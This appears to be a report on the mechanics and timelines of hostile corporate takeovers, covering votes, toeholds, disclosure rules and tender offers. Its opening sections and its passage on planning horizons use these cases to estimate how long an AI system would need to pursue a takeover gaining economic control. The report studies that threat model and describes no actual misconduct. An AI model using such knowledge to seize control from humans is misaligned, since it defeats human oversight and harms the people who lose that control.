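# How long hostile corporate takeovers take, and what that says about AI systems gaining economic control

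## What it means to control a company, and how control is contested

Control of a company is the power to choose a majority of its board of directors, the small group legally responsible for running it, and through the board to direct the use of what the company owns. A hostile takeover is an attempt by a bidder to win control of a company, the target, against the wishes of its board. Targets are usually public companies, whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange, so the bidder can bypass the board and deal directly with the shareholders.

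People who estimate the danger of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power that humans cannot take back, ask how long such a system would have to sustain a plan. Direct evidence is scarce because no such takeover has happened. Hostile corporate takeovers are much smaller, but they also involve seizing control against organised resistance, and public records date most of their steps. We can therefore count the decisions a bidder had to make and the days between them. It is harder to tell whether those counts apply to an AI system seeking economic control.

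### Shares, votes, the board and management

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and it normally comes with a vote. The rules depend on where the company has its legal home. For US public companies that is most often Delaware, whose law is the model for the rest of the country, according to Reinhart's *An Investor Overview of Hostile Takeovers in the United States*, a law firm's introduction to the subject. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it, each share has one vote unless the company's charter, its founding document, says otherwise. Some charters create a second class of shares with extra votes, held for example by a founder, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. A bidder could buy most of the ordinary shares in such a company and still lose every vote.

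Shareholders vote mainly to elect directors, once a year, at the annual meeting. Those who do not attend can sign a proxy, which authorises someone else to vote for them. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts the company's business and affairs under the board's direction, and the board ordinarily chooses the officers, such as the chief executive, who do the daily work. Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, rejects the popular idea that shareholders own and run the business.

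Someone who buys a majority of a company's votes gains control when their nominees fill most of the board seats. The day after buying 60% of a Delaware company, the buyer still cannot dismiss the chief executive, sell a factory or use the company's bank account. The old directors hold those powers until they resign, lose an election or are removed. The buyer also cannot merge the company into its own business just by voting for it, because under the Delaware Code's *§ 251. Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations* (2011) a merger starts with a resolution of each company's board. How soon the buyer gains control depends on the company's rules about who may call a meeting and when directors' terms end.

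The Italian bank UniCredit has run into this gap in Germany, where it has been trying to buy Commerzbank since 2024. Large German companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and dismisses the managers. *Unicredit-Chef will Commerzbank-Vorstände loswerden* (Hübner, 2026) reported that on 26 November 2026 UniCredit had every regulatory approval it needed and was days away from holding 47.6% of the votes. UniCredit wanted to remove at least some of the seven managers, but a shareholders' vote of no confidence would have been symbolic because only the supervisory board can dismiss them. It therefore asked for an extraordinary meeting to replace nine of the ten shareholder representatives on the supervisory board.

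That victory would still leave the board evenly split. Workers' representatives hold the other half of the seats, according to Business Standard's *UniCredit nears control in Commerzbank after it secures 48% stake*, and the chair's vote counts double in a tie. Andrea Orcel, UniCredit's chief executive, wants to be chair.

### Friendly and hostile bids

A takeover is friendly if the target's board supports it and hostile if the bidder goes ahead despite the board's opposition. "Hostile" does not imply unlawful, and a hostile bid can become friendly if the board gives in or negotiates a better price. A willing board lets the bidder inspect the company's books. A hostile bidder has to rely on public information, so it may miss problems at the company, and banks are warier of lending to it.

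A hostile contest usually runs in this order:

1. Stake: the bidder buys a minority holding, or toehold, on the market.
2. Disclosure: once the holding passes a set size, the bidder must identify itself publicly.
3. Offer: the bidder makes a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares directly from their holders at a stated price.
4. Defence: the board urges shareholders to refuse and puts legal obstacles in the bidder's way.
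5. Vote: the bidder asks shareholders to replace the directors, in what is known as a proxy fight.
6. Approvals: competition authorities and other regulators decide whether the purchase may go ahead.
7. Closing: the bidder pays for the shares and receives them.

The order of these steps varies in real contests. In Reinhart's outline, the bidder first buys a majority through the offer, then votes in new directors, who approve a merger that buys out the remaining shareholders. UniCredit likewise left the vote until after the approvals. But some defences make it ruinous to buy shares beyond a certain limit while the old board is in place, so a bidder facing one has to win the vote before it can complete the offer.

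### What each size of stake allows

From here on, the example is an invented company with 100 million shares, each carrying one vote. The shares trade at $20, so the market values the company at $2 billion. About 1 million shares change hands on an ordinary day. Under the bidder's control the company would be worth $26 a share, perhaps because the bidder would run it better or combine it with a business of its own. The difference of $6 a share, or $600 million in all, is the most the bidder can pay above the market price without losing money. If it buys every share at $25, it keeps $100 million of that before legal fees. In a real contest nobody knows what the company would be worth under the bidder's control, and bidders can badly overestimate it.

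| Stake | Shares | Cost at $20 | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 million | $100 million | In the US, the holder must identify itself publicly |
| 30% | 30 million | $600 million | In the UK and much of the EU, the holder must offer to buy all the other shares |
| Just over 50% | 50,000,001 | Just over $1 billion | The holder can win an ordinary vote whoever else turns up |
| 90% | 90 million | $1.8 billion | In Delaware, the holder can remove the remaining shareholders by a shortened merger |

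A real purchase would cost more than this, because heavy buying pushes up the price and few holders sell to a bidder without a premium. Trading volume is also a constraint, since 30 million shares equal the company's entire volume over thirty days.

A 5% stake gives its owner very little power. It matters because the owner can no longer stay hidden.

The law in some countries starts to treat a shareholder as controlling a company at 30% of the votes. The UK's Takeover Code, which governs bids there, defines control as an interest in shares carrying 30% or more of the voting rights, according to a note on the legal news site JD Supra. Delaware's rules on conflicts of interest count somebody with a third of the votes as a controlling stockholder if that person also has managerial authority over the company and the two together amount to the power of a majority owner. Delaware's definition determines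 which deals need extra safeguards, but doesn't give the shareholder a board seat. Both rules suggest that a shareholder can control a company with less than half the shares.

Just over 50% of the voting power is enough to win most shareholder votes, but it doesn't determine when they are held, and a charter can require more than a simple majority for some decisions. A majority owner can also force the remaining shareholders to sell, which is called a squeeze-out. In Delaware, it can do this through the ordinary merger that Reinhart describes, once its own directors are in place. The Delaware Code's *§ 253. Merger of parent corporation and subsidiary corporation or corporations* (2025) allows a quicker merger if the owner holds at least 90% of each class of shares.

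### How a minority can win a vote

Many shareholders do not vote, so those who do have a larger share of the votes cast than of the company. Suppose the bidder holds 30% of the example company and turnout is 60%. The bidder then has 30 million of the 60 million votes cast, which is one vote short of a majority. Its opponents can tie if they get every other vote, but the bidder wins if the owner of even one of those shares sides with it.

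The 60% turnout is an assumption, and a bitter contest may well bring out more voters than a routine meeting does. Higher turnout makes the bidder's task harder, though less than one might expect. At 80%, the other shareholders cast 50 million votes and the bidder needs just over 10 million of them, or about a fifth. In general, a bidder with a fraction *s* of the shares needs more than (*t*/2 − *s*) / (*t* − *s*) of the votes that other holders cast, where *t* is the fraction of all shares voted, including the bidder's own.

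The votes a bidder needs also depend on what shareholders are voting on. In director elections, Delaware's default rule is plurality, which means the nominees with the most votes win even without a majority. The Corporate Governance Advisor (2026), a journal for company lawyers, reports that nearly 66% of the companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, require some form of majority instead, but that figure is for uncontested elections. To remove directors before their terms end, the Delaware Code requires a majority of all shares entitled to vote, so shareholders who don't vote in effect count against the bidder. With the same 30% stake and 60% turnout, the bidder would now need more than 20 million of the other 30 million votes, or more than two thirds. If the board is staggered, meaning that only part of it comes up for election each year, shareholders can by default remove a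 director only for cause, such as misconduct, so even a majority may have to wait for directors' terms to end.

UniCredit's stake in Commerzbank shows that a bidder can be confident of a majority at shareholder meetings while owning less than half the shares. In July 2026 Business Standard described UniCredit's 47.6% as just short of control and reported that it would need majority ownership to name all the shareholder representatives. By November Hübner treated its majority at the coming meeting as certain. Low attendance explains most of the difference between these two assessments. Commerzbank (2025) counted valid votes from only about 48 to 50% of its capital on several items at its 2025 annual meeting. The Austrian magazine trend's *UniCredit kratzt an 50-Prozent-Anteil der Commerzbank* also reports that UniCredit already had a majority at meetings because all shareholders are almost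 never represented. To match UniCredit's 47.6%, its opponents would need about 91% of all the other votes to be cast against it.

### Moves, waits and two kinds of time

This report uses four terms to describe how long a takeover takes. A move is a decision by the bidder that changes its legal position, such as crossing a disclosure threshold, launching an offer or nominating directors. Research, drafting and calls to shareholders do not count as moves, though they may take up most of the labour. An imposed wait is a period the bidder cannot shorten by working faster, because a law, a court, a regulator or the company's charter sets it. Elapsed time is the number of calendar days, and work time is the hours of labour spent on the task.

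UniCredit's request for a meeting was one move. It became public on 26 November 2026, and the meeting is set for 4 February, according to UA.News' *Italian bank UniCredit seeks no-confidence vote in Commerzbank board*, which relays a report by the German broadcaster Tagesschau. The elapsed time is 70 days. Hübner had expected a meeting in January under the usual notice periods, so those periods probably account for most of the 70 days and the choice of date for the rest. The work time is unknown, but drawing up a request and a list of candidates takes less than ten weeks, and much of that work must have been done before the request went in. UniCredit later added seven motions of no confidence, one for each manager. These were not moves by the definition above, because the votes could not remove anybody.

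Waiting periods in a takeover contest can overlap, so adding them all up overstates the contest's length. If a 30-day wait and a 70-day wait begin on the same day, both are over after 70 days, not 100. The bidder may also have work to do during a wait, because regulators ask questions, the target sues and shareholders want meetings. But even a bidder that did all its own work in an afternoon would still have had to wait until February for its vote, sticking to its plan and keeping its money committed. An AI system's planning horizon, meaning how far ahead it must be able to hold and pursue a plan, could therefore differ greatly depending on whether one measures it in hours of work or calendar days.

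## Buying a first stake and having to disclose it

A bidder can buy a target's shares on the stock exchange for weeks before the target learns that anyone wants to take it over. This first stake, called a toehold, is valuable mostly because the shares cost less than they will once the takeover becomes public. The saving can decide whether a bid is worth making at all, partly because shareholders may turn down an offer that would make them all richer.

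### Why small shareholders hold out

In the example company, shares trade at $20 and would be worth $26 under the bidder's control. Suppose the bidder owns nothing yet and offers $25 for every share, on condition that it gets a majority. The shareholders would together gain $500 million by accepting. But a shareholder who owns 1,000 of the 100 million shares will almost certainly not affect whether the bid succeeds. If it fails, she has her shares at $20 whatever she decided. If it succeeds, she gets $25 for each share she sells, but each share she keeps is worth $26. She does better by refusing, and so does everyone else in her position, so the bid fails.

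Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published this argument in 1980. Economists call it the free-rider problem, because each shareholder hopes to benefit from the bidder's improvements without giving the bidder a share of the gain. Nobody sells below $26. At $26 the bidder pays $2.6 billion for a company worth $2.6 billion and still has to pay its lawyers and banks. A bidder that doesn't already own shares therefore has no reason to start.

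Real bidders do start takeovers, so at least one of the assumptions must be too strong. They are that everybody knows the $26 figure, that no shareholder is big enough to swing the result, and that people who refuse can keep their shares. The last is often false. If a majority owner forces the holdouts to sell at the same $25, they gain nothing by waiting. Grossman and Hart proposed a related remedy, letting a successful bidder take some value from the shareholders who stayed.

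Holding out may still raise the price. *Merger Negotiations and the Toehold Puzzle* (Betton, Eckbo and Thorburn, 2008) examined 10,806 first bids for US public companies between 1973 and 2002. In hostile contests, the final offer averaged 60.9% above the share price about two months before the first bid, compared with 45.1% in friendly ones. We can't tell from this how much of the gain went to the shareholders, because nobody observes the real equivalent of the $26.

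### What a toehold is worth

The problem doesn't affect shares that the bidder already owns. If the bidder in the example buys 5 million shares at $20 and then wins control, those shares are worth $26 each, a gain of $30 million before costs. The bidder keeps that gain even if it has to pay the full $26 for each of the other 95 million shares.

More generally, a bidder that holds a fraction *α* of the company and pays everyone else full value keeps *αG*, where *G* is the total increase in the company's value. The bid is worth making only if *αG* exceeds its cost. Here *G* is $600 million, so a bidder facing $40 million in fees would need a toehold of more than 6.7%. The bidder can also profit if a rival wins, by selling its shares to the rival. At $25 a share, its 5 million shares would bring a profit of $25 million.

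A toehold may also lower the price that other shareholders will accept, as Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1986. In their model, shareholders don't know how much the bidder could improve the company and must judge this from its decision to bid. A bidder with a small stake needs a large improvement to cover its costs, so shareholders infer from its bid that the company could be worth much more, and they hold out for a high price. They infer less when the bidder has a large stake, because it can profit from a modest improvement, and so they accept a lower premium.

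In a 1999 paper, Jeremy Bulow, Ming Huang and Paul Klemperer modeled competition between bidders. They assumed that the company is worth about the same to each bidder, but that each has its own imperfect estimate of that worth. A bidder with a toehold bids aggressively because, if it loses, a higher price means it receives more for its own shares. A rival without a stake bids more cautiously, because beating an aggressive opponent suggests that the opponent's estimate was low and that the company may be worth less than the rival thought. The rival's caution makes it safer for the bidder with the toehold to be aggressive, so a small toehold can have a large effect on who wins.

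Earlier studies that Betton and colleagues review find that bidders with toeholds win more often, and pay lower premiums when they win. These are correlations, and bidders may simply buy toeholds in companies that look easier to take over. There is also some evidence that rivals offset the first bidder's advantage by buying toeholds of their own, since those who entered a contest had, on average, stakes about as large as the first bidder's.

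### Why most bidders buy none

Only 13% of first bidders in the study by Betton and colleagues had a toehold, although these advantages suggest that nearly all of them would. The share fell from 22% before 1990 to 7% afterwards. Toeholds were more common among hostile bidders.

| First bids, 1973–2002 | Had a toehold | Average size, if any | Bought shares in the last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
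| Hostile | 50% | 11% | 15% |
| Friendly | 11% | 22% | 2% |
| All | 13% | 20% | 3% |

Their explanation is that a toehold can antagonise the target. They model an auction between two bidders, each with its own valuation of the company between 0 and 1. Leaving out fees and the cost of resistance, the best bid for a bidder with valuation *v* and toehold *α* is (*v* + *α*) / (1 + *α*). Without a toehold, it bids its valuation. With a valuation of 0.5 and a toehold of 10%, it bids about 0.545, or 9% above its valuation. The shareholders benefit from the higher bid, but the managers are more likely to lose their jobs. Some managers will therefore refuse to talk to a bidder with a toehold, even though they would have negotiated with one that had no stake.

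A bidder that is refused loses access to the target's books and may have to fight its defences. It also loses the chance of a termination fee, which targets commonly agree to pay if they withdraw from a signed merger. A bidder who hopes for a friendly deal should therefore buy either no toehold or one large enough to make up for a refusal. Betton and colleagues estimate that the break-even toehold is 9% of the target on average. If the target's managers would fight any bidder, a toehold can't make them more hostile.

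The theory fits the gap between hostile and friendly bids. It fits less well with the fact that half of hostile bidders bought no toehold, although the cost of buying shares may explain some of those cases. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because the theory holds that toeholds provoke some of the hostility. The study also counts a target as friendly whenever its sources recorded no response.

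Of the 970 bidders whose toeholds the researchers could date, 91% had held target shares for at least six months before the bid. Some of them must have bought their shares with no takeover in mind, so this figure doesn't show how far ahead bidders plan. But measuring a takeover from the first public offer can miss half a year or more.

### How fast a bidder can buy

A bidder who buys a tenth of the example company's daily trading volume gets 100,000 shares a day and reaches 5% in 50 trading days, or ten weeks. Reaching 9%, the stake that would make a toehold worthwhile against a target open to negotiation, takes 90 trading days. Reaching 30% takes 300, which is more than a year.

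Buying a fifth of the trading volume would halve these times but cost more. If the bidder pays $21 a share on average instead of $20, its gain on 5 million shares falls from $30 million to $25 million. The bidder can also save time by buying a block from one large holder, if one is willing to sell. Large purchases may require the bidder to file an antitrust notice and wait before going ahead.

The bidder spends the ten weeks waiting for other shareholders to sell. No rule requires this wait, and a broker's software can place the orders in moments.

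### Schedule 13D

In the US, anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on a public form called Schedule 13D. A beneficial owner is anyone with the power to vote or sell the shares, even if the shares are registered in someone else's name.

On the form, the buyer must state who it is, where the money came from, how many shares it holds and what it traded in the previous sixty days. It must also describe any contracts it has concerning the shares and explain why it bought them, including any plan to seek board seats, merge the company or sell parts of it. Investors who don't intend to influence control can file a shorter form, Schedule 13G, but a bidder can't.

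For decades the buyer had ten calendar days to file. The SEC rule *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) cut the deadline to five business days, starting in February 2024. The buyer must also report any later material change within two business days.

The bidder doesn't have to wait for this deadline. It may file on the first day and launch an offer on the second, or keep buying until the report is due. If the example bidder passes 5% on a Monday, it has until the following Monday and can buy another 500,000 shares, which takes it to 5.5%. Under the old rule, the deadline would have been three days later, on Thursday, and it could have bought 800,000. The bidder can therefore buy 300,000 fewer cheap shares under the new rule, and these would have been worth $1.8 million to it if the takeover succeeded.

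Few buyers had been using the extra days to buy much. SEC staff studied 2,370 timely reports from 2011 to 2021, in which the buyer had typically built its stake through a series of market trades. By the fifth business day after passing 5%, 80% of the buyers had finished buying. The other 20% kept buying, but only 3% acquired a tenth or more of their stake after that day, and 1% a quarter or more. The staff did not publish a comparable figure for purchases between passing 5% and the fifth day, so buyers acquired more before disclosure than these figures show. Many of the buyers were activist investors, who press a company to change its strategy or its board and usually don't want to own it, so they had less reason than a bidder to keep buying.

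The SEC looked separately at 534 buyers who had used all ten days allowed for filing. Their targets' shares outperformed the market by about 3% on average between the seventh day and the day after the filing. Anyone who sold in those days without knowing about the stake missed that gain.

Other people often seem to know about the stake before the filer reports it. Trading by others peaked on the day the filer passed 5% and stayed unusually high until the filing. Some of them may have been reacting to the filer's purchases or to the same news as the filer. But one study the SEC cites found that the best clients of the filer's broker bought more of the target than other institutions did in the ten days before disclosure. Another found that company insiders bought at the same time as the activist.

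Pierre Collin-Dufresne and Vyacheslav Fos tested in 2015 whether standard market statistics could detect this buying. They compared days when Schedule 13D filers traded with other days. Prices rose on the buying days, but the usual measures of informed trading, which should detect buyers who know something the market doesn't, were lower than normal. Part of their explanation is that the filers tended to trade when the market was already active. A low reading on those measures therefore doesn't rule out a hidden buyer.

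The SEC made many proposals in 2026, but none appears to change the five-day deadline. Those that the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) listed in its July bulletin mainly concerned companies' own reports and sales of new securities.

### Derivatives and groups

An investor can profit from a rising share price without owning the share by using a cash-settled derivative. This is a contract, usually with a bank, that pays out the change in the share price in cash. The contract gives the investor no vote, but banks often buy the underlying shares to cover their own risk. Regulators worry that the investor could later obtain those shares or influence how the bank votes them.

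In 2022 the SEC proposed treating certain holders of these contracts as owners of the shares. It dropped the proposal in 2023 and instead explained how the existing rule could apply to these holders. For example, the rule could apply if the contract in practice gives the holder power over the votes, or if it forms part of a scheme to evade disclosure. The SEC also clarified what Schedule 13D filers must report about their derivatives.

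Europe has gone further, partly because of a German case. In 2008 the car-parts maker Schaeffler used cash-settled contracts to build a large position in Continental, a much bigger competitor, before announcing a bid. The German regulator found no breach of the law. Germany later changed the law so that such contracts count towards the disclosure thresholds, as they do in the UK. UniCredit had to report the derivatives it used to build much of its early position in Commerzbank.

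Splitting a stake among several buyers doesn't avoid disclosure if they are acting together. US law treats a group of people who combine to buy, hold, vote or sell shares as a single person, so four funds with 2% each that agree to vote together must file as the owners of 8%. Shareholders can discuss a company without becoming a group, but under the SEC's 2023 guidance they may become one if an investor who is about to file tells others about the filing to get them to buy first, and they do. The UK and Germany have similar rules for parties "acting in concert", and apply them to the mandatory bid as well as to disclosure.

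### Thresholds in the UK and Germany, and the mandatory bid

The UK and Germany require disclosure earlier than the US does, and they also impose a duty that US federal law doesn't. The table gives both countries' rules as of 2025.

| | First report | Time to report | Duty to bid for all shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Above 5% | Five business days | None |
| UK | 3%, then every further 1% | Two trading days | 30% |
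| Germany | 3%, then 5%, 10% and further steps | Four trading days | 30% |

If the example company were British, the bidder would reach 3% after 30 trading days and hold about 3.2% when its report was due. In the US, it would hold 5.5% after 55 trading days. At a gain of $6 a share, the bidder would make about $19 million on the British stake and $33 million on the American one. Earlier disclosure therefore makes the hidden stage of a takeover shorter and less profitable.

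The mandatory bid is meant to stop anyone from gaining control gradually through the market without paying the other shareholders for it. In the UK, the offer must be in cash, at no less than the highest price the bidder has paid in the previous twelve months. If the example bidder has bought 30 million shares for a little over $600 million, paying at most $21 a share, it must now offer $21 a share for the other 70 million, so it needs another $1.47 billion ready. The UK also counts derivatives towards the 30% threshold, while Germany counts only votes.

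Many large holders stop just short of the 30% threshold for a mandatory offer. Peel Holdings was the largest shareholder in Harworth, an English land regeneration company, when one of its subsidiaries made a surprise cash offer for the rest on 6 August 2026. Alliance News' *Harworth says "opportunistically timed" bid from Peel undervalues firm* (2026) put the stake held by another Peel subsidiary and its concert parties at 97.9 million shares, or 29.96%. About 130,000 more shares would have taken them to 30%. Because they were still below it, the offer seems to have been voluntary, which left Peel freer to attach conditions.

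Peel offered 172.5p a share, 20% above the last price before the bid. It does not have to pay that premium on the 97.9 million shares it already owns, which saves it about £28 million. Other shareholders, however, could get more by selling on the exchange than by selling to Peel. Harworth's shares rose to 174.6p on the first morning, according to AJ Bell's *Harworth contemplates surprise takeover offer from largest shareholder*. They were still above the offer on 26 August, at 178.2p, when the company repeated its rejection, according to AJ Bell's *Harworth reiterates rejection of takeover approach by Peel-owned firm*.

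A holder can also cross 30% without buying anything, because when a company buys back and cancels shares, everyone who keeps theirs owns a larger percentage. For a holder at 29.96%, a buyback of less than 0.15% of the company would be enough. HSF Kramer reports that changes to the Takeover Code that took effect in February 2026 clarify when a buyback triggers a mandatory offer.

The Takeover Panel, which administers the Code, opened a further consultation in July. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Panel proposes changes to the notes on acting in concert, particularly for agreements that limit a shareholder's purchases or commit its votes to the board. Another firm, Reed Smith, says the proposals would not change the mandatory-bid thresholds.

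### Musk and Twitter

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 shows the whole sequence, including a breach of the disclosure rule. The dates below come mainly from the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2026) against Musk and the trust through which he bought the shares. They are allegations, which the trust neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Days since the first purchase |
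|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Musk's broker starts buying | 0 |
| 14 March | The stake passes 5% | 42 |
| 24 March | The report falls due, with the stake above 7% | 52 |
| 4 April | Musk discloses a stake of more than 9% | 63 |
| 13 April | He offers to buy the company | 72 |
| 25 April | He and Twitter sign a merger agreement | 84 |
| Late October | The purchase closes | About 270 |

In the first 84 days, Musk passed 5%, made an offer and signed an agreement. No law made him wait between these steps. Buying the first 5% took half of this time, including eight days when the broker was waiting to hear whether to go beyond 5%. Twitter's board adopted a poison pill after the offer but agreed to sell ten days later. The last six months were slower, partly because Musk tried to withdraw and Twitter sued to hold him to the deal.

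From 25 March to 1 April, after the missed deadline, the trust bought about 13 million more shares for just over $500 million, according to the complaint. The average daily prices were between $38 and $41. On 4 April, the day of the disclosure, Twitter's shares rose 27% to $49.97. At that price the trust would have paid about $144 million more for the same shares, close to the $150 million that the SEC said Musk had saved by disclosing late.

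Twitter's leaders knew about the stake before the public did. On 27 March Musk told a director that he owned at least 7%, and on 31 March he told the chair and the chief executive that buying the company was one of his options. He still made his first disclosure on Schedule 13G, the form for investors who don't seek influence, and filed a Schedule 13D the next day.

The SEC sued in January 2025 and asked the court to make Musk repay the $150 million and pay a fine. He called the delay inadvertent and accused the agency of singling him out. According to Malay Mail's *Judge rejects Elon Musk’s bid to dismiss SEC case* (2026), he also argued that the SEC had sought penalties of only $100,000 in similar cases. In February 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to dismiss the suit. She wrote that Congress meant to stop investors from buying shares cheaply while they pursue control.

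Three months later the two sides settled. The trust agreed to pay $1.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the SEC agreed to drop its claims against Musk personally once the court approved the settlement, according to the SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026). The Daily Record's *Elon Musk settles SEC lawsuit over Twitter disclosures; $1.5M fine imposed* (2026) reports that Musk didn't have to give up any of the money he had allegedly saved. The court approved the settlement on 8 July 2026, according to Washenko's *Judge approves $1.5 million SEC-Musk settlement over Twitter investment* (2026). Judge Sooknanan had reservations, but Fortune (2026) reports that she considered her power to reject the settlement very limited.

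### How hidden stakes come to light, and what follows

Musk disclosed his stake himself, as late filers often do. Schedule 13D lists the trades of the previous sixty days, so a late report can show when the buyer passed 5%. Unusual trading volume may alert a company earlier, and many companies pay specialists to watch their share registers. Large US investment managers must also publish their holdings every quarter. In the UK, a public company can require anyone it suspects of having an interest in its shares to say whether they do. If they don't answer, the company can ask a court to suspend the voting rights on those shares.

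Late reports are common in the US. The SEC estimated that 29% of first Schedule 13D filings in 2022 missed the deadline. The figure was about 11% for filings from 2011 to 2021 that looked like campaigns. Penalties are small compared with the sums at stake in a takeover. Elon Musk agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle the SEC's case over his Twitter stake, which an SEC spokesperson said would be the agency's largest penalty for a late ownership report, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million over SEC Twitter Stake Case*. The penalty was 1% of what the SEC said Musk had saved by reporting late, and the court approved it more than three and a half years after he took control of Twitter.

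The target can sue as well, but US courts rarely undo a share purchase because the buyer reported it late. In *Rondeau v. Mosinee Paper* (1975), a businessman had filed about three months after the deadline, and an appeals court ruled that he could not vote the shares he had bought in the meantime. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling because he had since made the disclosure and the company could not show irreparable harm.

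German law is harsher on this point. A holder who fails to report generally loses the votes on its shares until it reports, and for a further six months if it broke the rule deliberately or through gross negligence. A bidder with 30% of the company could therefore be unable to vote at a shareholders' meeting.

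## Making an offer directly to shareholders

Shares usually cost more once the bidder has disclosed its stake, and buying a majority on the exchange could take more than a year. A tender offer is quicker, and the bidder can make it conditional on enough shareholders accepting. In the US, a bidder can own a majority about four weeks after launching an offer if no takeover defence or regulator delays it.

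### A US offer, day by day

Suppose the bidder has already bought 5 million of the example company's 100 million shares at $20 each. It offers $23 for each of the other 95 million, on condition that it ends up with a majority, and later raises the price to $25. This calendar leaves out public holidays, antitrust review and defences such as poison pills.

| Business day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
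| 1 | Monday, week 1 | The bidder opens the offer at $23 and files its documents |
| 10 | Friday, week 2 | The board's deadline to respond; it recommends rejection |
| 16 | Monday, week 4 | The bidder raises its price to $25 |
| 20 | Friday, week 4 | The offer would have closed here without the increase |
| 25 | Friday, week 5 | The offer closes at midnight, with 62 million shares tendered |
| 26 onwards | Week 6 | The bidder pays $1.55 billion and owns 67% of the company |

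Under the SEC's *Regulation 14D*, day 1 of the offer is the day the bidder gives shareholders the means to accept it. The bidder must file a disclosure document, Schedule TO, the same day and deliver a copy to the target. If the bidder asks for the target's list of shareholders, the target must either hand it over or send out the bidder's documents itself.

With a few exceptions, the SEC's *Regulation 14E* bars the bidder from buying shares outside the offer between the public announcement and the offer's close. The bidder therefore has to finish building its toehold before announcing the offer.

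The target's board has ten business days to recommend acceptance or rejection, declare itself neutral, or explain why it can't take a position. The SEC's *Tender Offers* (1979), which introduced this duty, argued that a board free to stay silent would speak only when it helped its tactics.

The same release set the minimum of 20 business days. The SEC thought shorter offers led shareholders into hasty decisions, and the documents had to reach them by post, often through a broker or bank. It rejected a proposal for 30 business days as unnecessarily long. It also wanted one national rule, because 36 states had passed their own takeover laws since 1968 and many seemed to favour targets.

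If the bidder changes the price or the percentage of shares it seeks, it must keep the offer open for at least ten more business days. These days can overlap with the original 20. In the example, the price increase on day 16 delays the offer's close by a week, but an increase on day 11 would not have delayed it. For other material changes, the SEC generally expects at least five business days, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

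Shareholders can withdraw their shares at any time until the offer closes. The 1979 rules allowed this only for the first 15 business days, but the SEC extended the right to the whole offer in amendments printed in the Federal Register (1986). Someone who tenders in week 1 can therefore take the shares back in week 4 and sell them to a rival bidder. The U.S. Code also lets shareholders withdraw after 60 days, which protects them if the bidder closes its offer but delays buying the shares. Once the offer ends, the bidder must promptly pay for the shares or return them.

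The bidder launches the offer, raises the price and buys the shares. These three moves take 33 calendar days from launch to close. A bidder that offered $25 from the start could have finished in 26 days, but no amount of preparation would have shortened the offer further.

### Buying out the remaining shareholders

The bidder now controls 67% of the votes, and other people own the remaining 33 million shares. It will usually want those too, because while minority shareholders remain, it can't treat the company's cash and assets as its own, and they receive a third of the gains from any improvement it makes. It removes them through a second-step merger, the usual form of squeeze-out, normally at the offer price. At $25 a share, this costs another $825 million.

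How long the merger takes depends on the bidder's stake and the target's board. In Delaware, a bidder that owns 90% of the target can complete a short-form merger in days, without approval from the target's board or shareholders. A bidder with less than 90% can reopen the offer for a subsequent offering period of at least three business days. It pays for shares as holders tender them, and under the SEC's *Additional withdrawal rights* rule it need not let holders withdraw them.

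A bidder with only a bare majority can still avoid a shareholder vote if the target's board has signed a merger agreement that allows it. In Baker McKenzie's indicative timeline for a friendly cash deal, the offer and the merger both close 40 to 45 days after signing. A hostile bidder can use the same procedure if the board gives in and signs such an agreement before the offer closes.

A board that resists can delay the merger until the bidder replaces the directors. A Delaware statute can also block the merger for three years if the bidder passed 15% of the votes without the board's prior approval. The block doesn't apply to a bidder that goes from below 15% to at least 85% in a single transaction, not counting certain insider shares. At 67%, the example bidder might have to wait the full three years. Because of this risk, hostile offers to Delaware companies are often conditional on the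 statute not applying.

Shareholders who think the merger price is too low can ask a Delaware court to determine the fair value of their shares. This may raise the bidder's costs, but it doesn't usually delay the merger.

### When shareholders accept a bad offer

The free-rider problem leads shareholders to refuse an offer that would make them all richer. A bidder can also structure an offer so that shareholders accept it even though it makes them poorer.

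Suppose the bidder seeks only 46 million shares at $23, enough to raise its stake to 51%. It announces that it will then use its majority to force out the owners of the other 49 million at $15. Shareholders would receive an average of $18.87 a share, less than the $20 their shares were worth before the bid.

A small shareholder does better by tendering her shares, even if she hopes the bid will fail. If everyone tenders, the bidder pays $23 for about 48% of each holder's shares and $15 for the rest. If she refuses and the bid succeeds, she gets $15 for all of hers. If the bid fails, her decision makes no difference.

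Several rules reduce this pressure. The 20-day minimum gives shareholders time to hear from the board and other bidders time to appear. If shareholders tender more shares than the bidder wants, it must buy the same fraction of each holder's tendered shares (pro rata acceptance). Without this rule, shareholders would race to tender before the bidder had enough. The statute applies this rule only to shares tendered in the first ten days, but the SEC later extended it to the whole offer.

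Since 1986 a bidder has also had to open its offer to every holder of the class of shares and pay each of them the highest price it pays anyone in the offer. Someone who tendered in week 1 at $23 therefore receives $25 after the increase. The SEC proposed these rules in July 1985, shortly after a Delaware court allowed the oil company Unocal to offer to buy back shares from everyone except the investor trying to take it over.

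These equal-treatment rules cover the price paid in the offer but not the price of a later merger, so US federal law would still permit the $23 and $15 scheme. Such offers were common in the early 1980s and are now rare, mainly because state laws and boards' defences made them hard to complete.

The UK and Canada deal with the problem more directly by requiring bidders to keep an offer open after it has succeeded. A shareholder can wait to see whether the bidder wins a majority and still accept at the same price, so she doesn't have to tender out of fear that everyone else will.

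### Why most shares arrive at the end

According to the SEC's 1979 release, shareholders tender most shares on the last day of an offer. They have little reason to act sooner, because under the rules early acceptance doesn't earn a higher price or faster payment, and waiting leaves them free to sell on the exchange or take a better offer. Professional investors therefore often instruct their banks only hours before the deadline.

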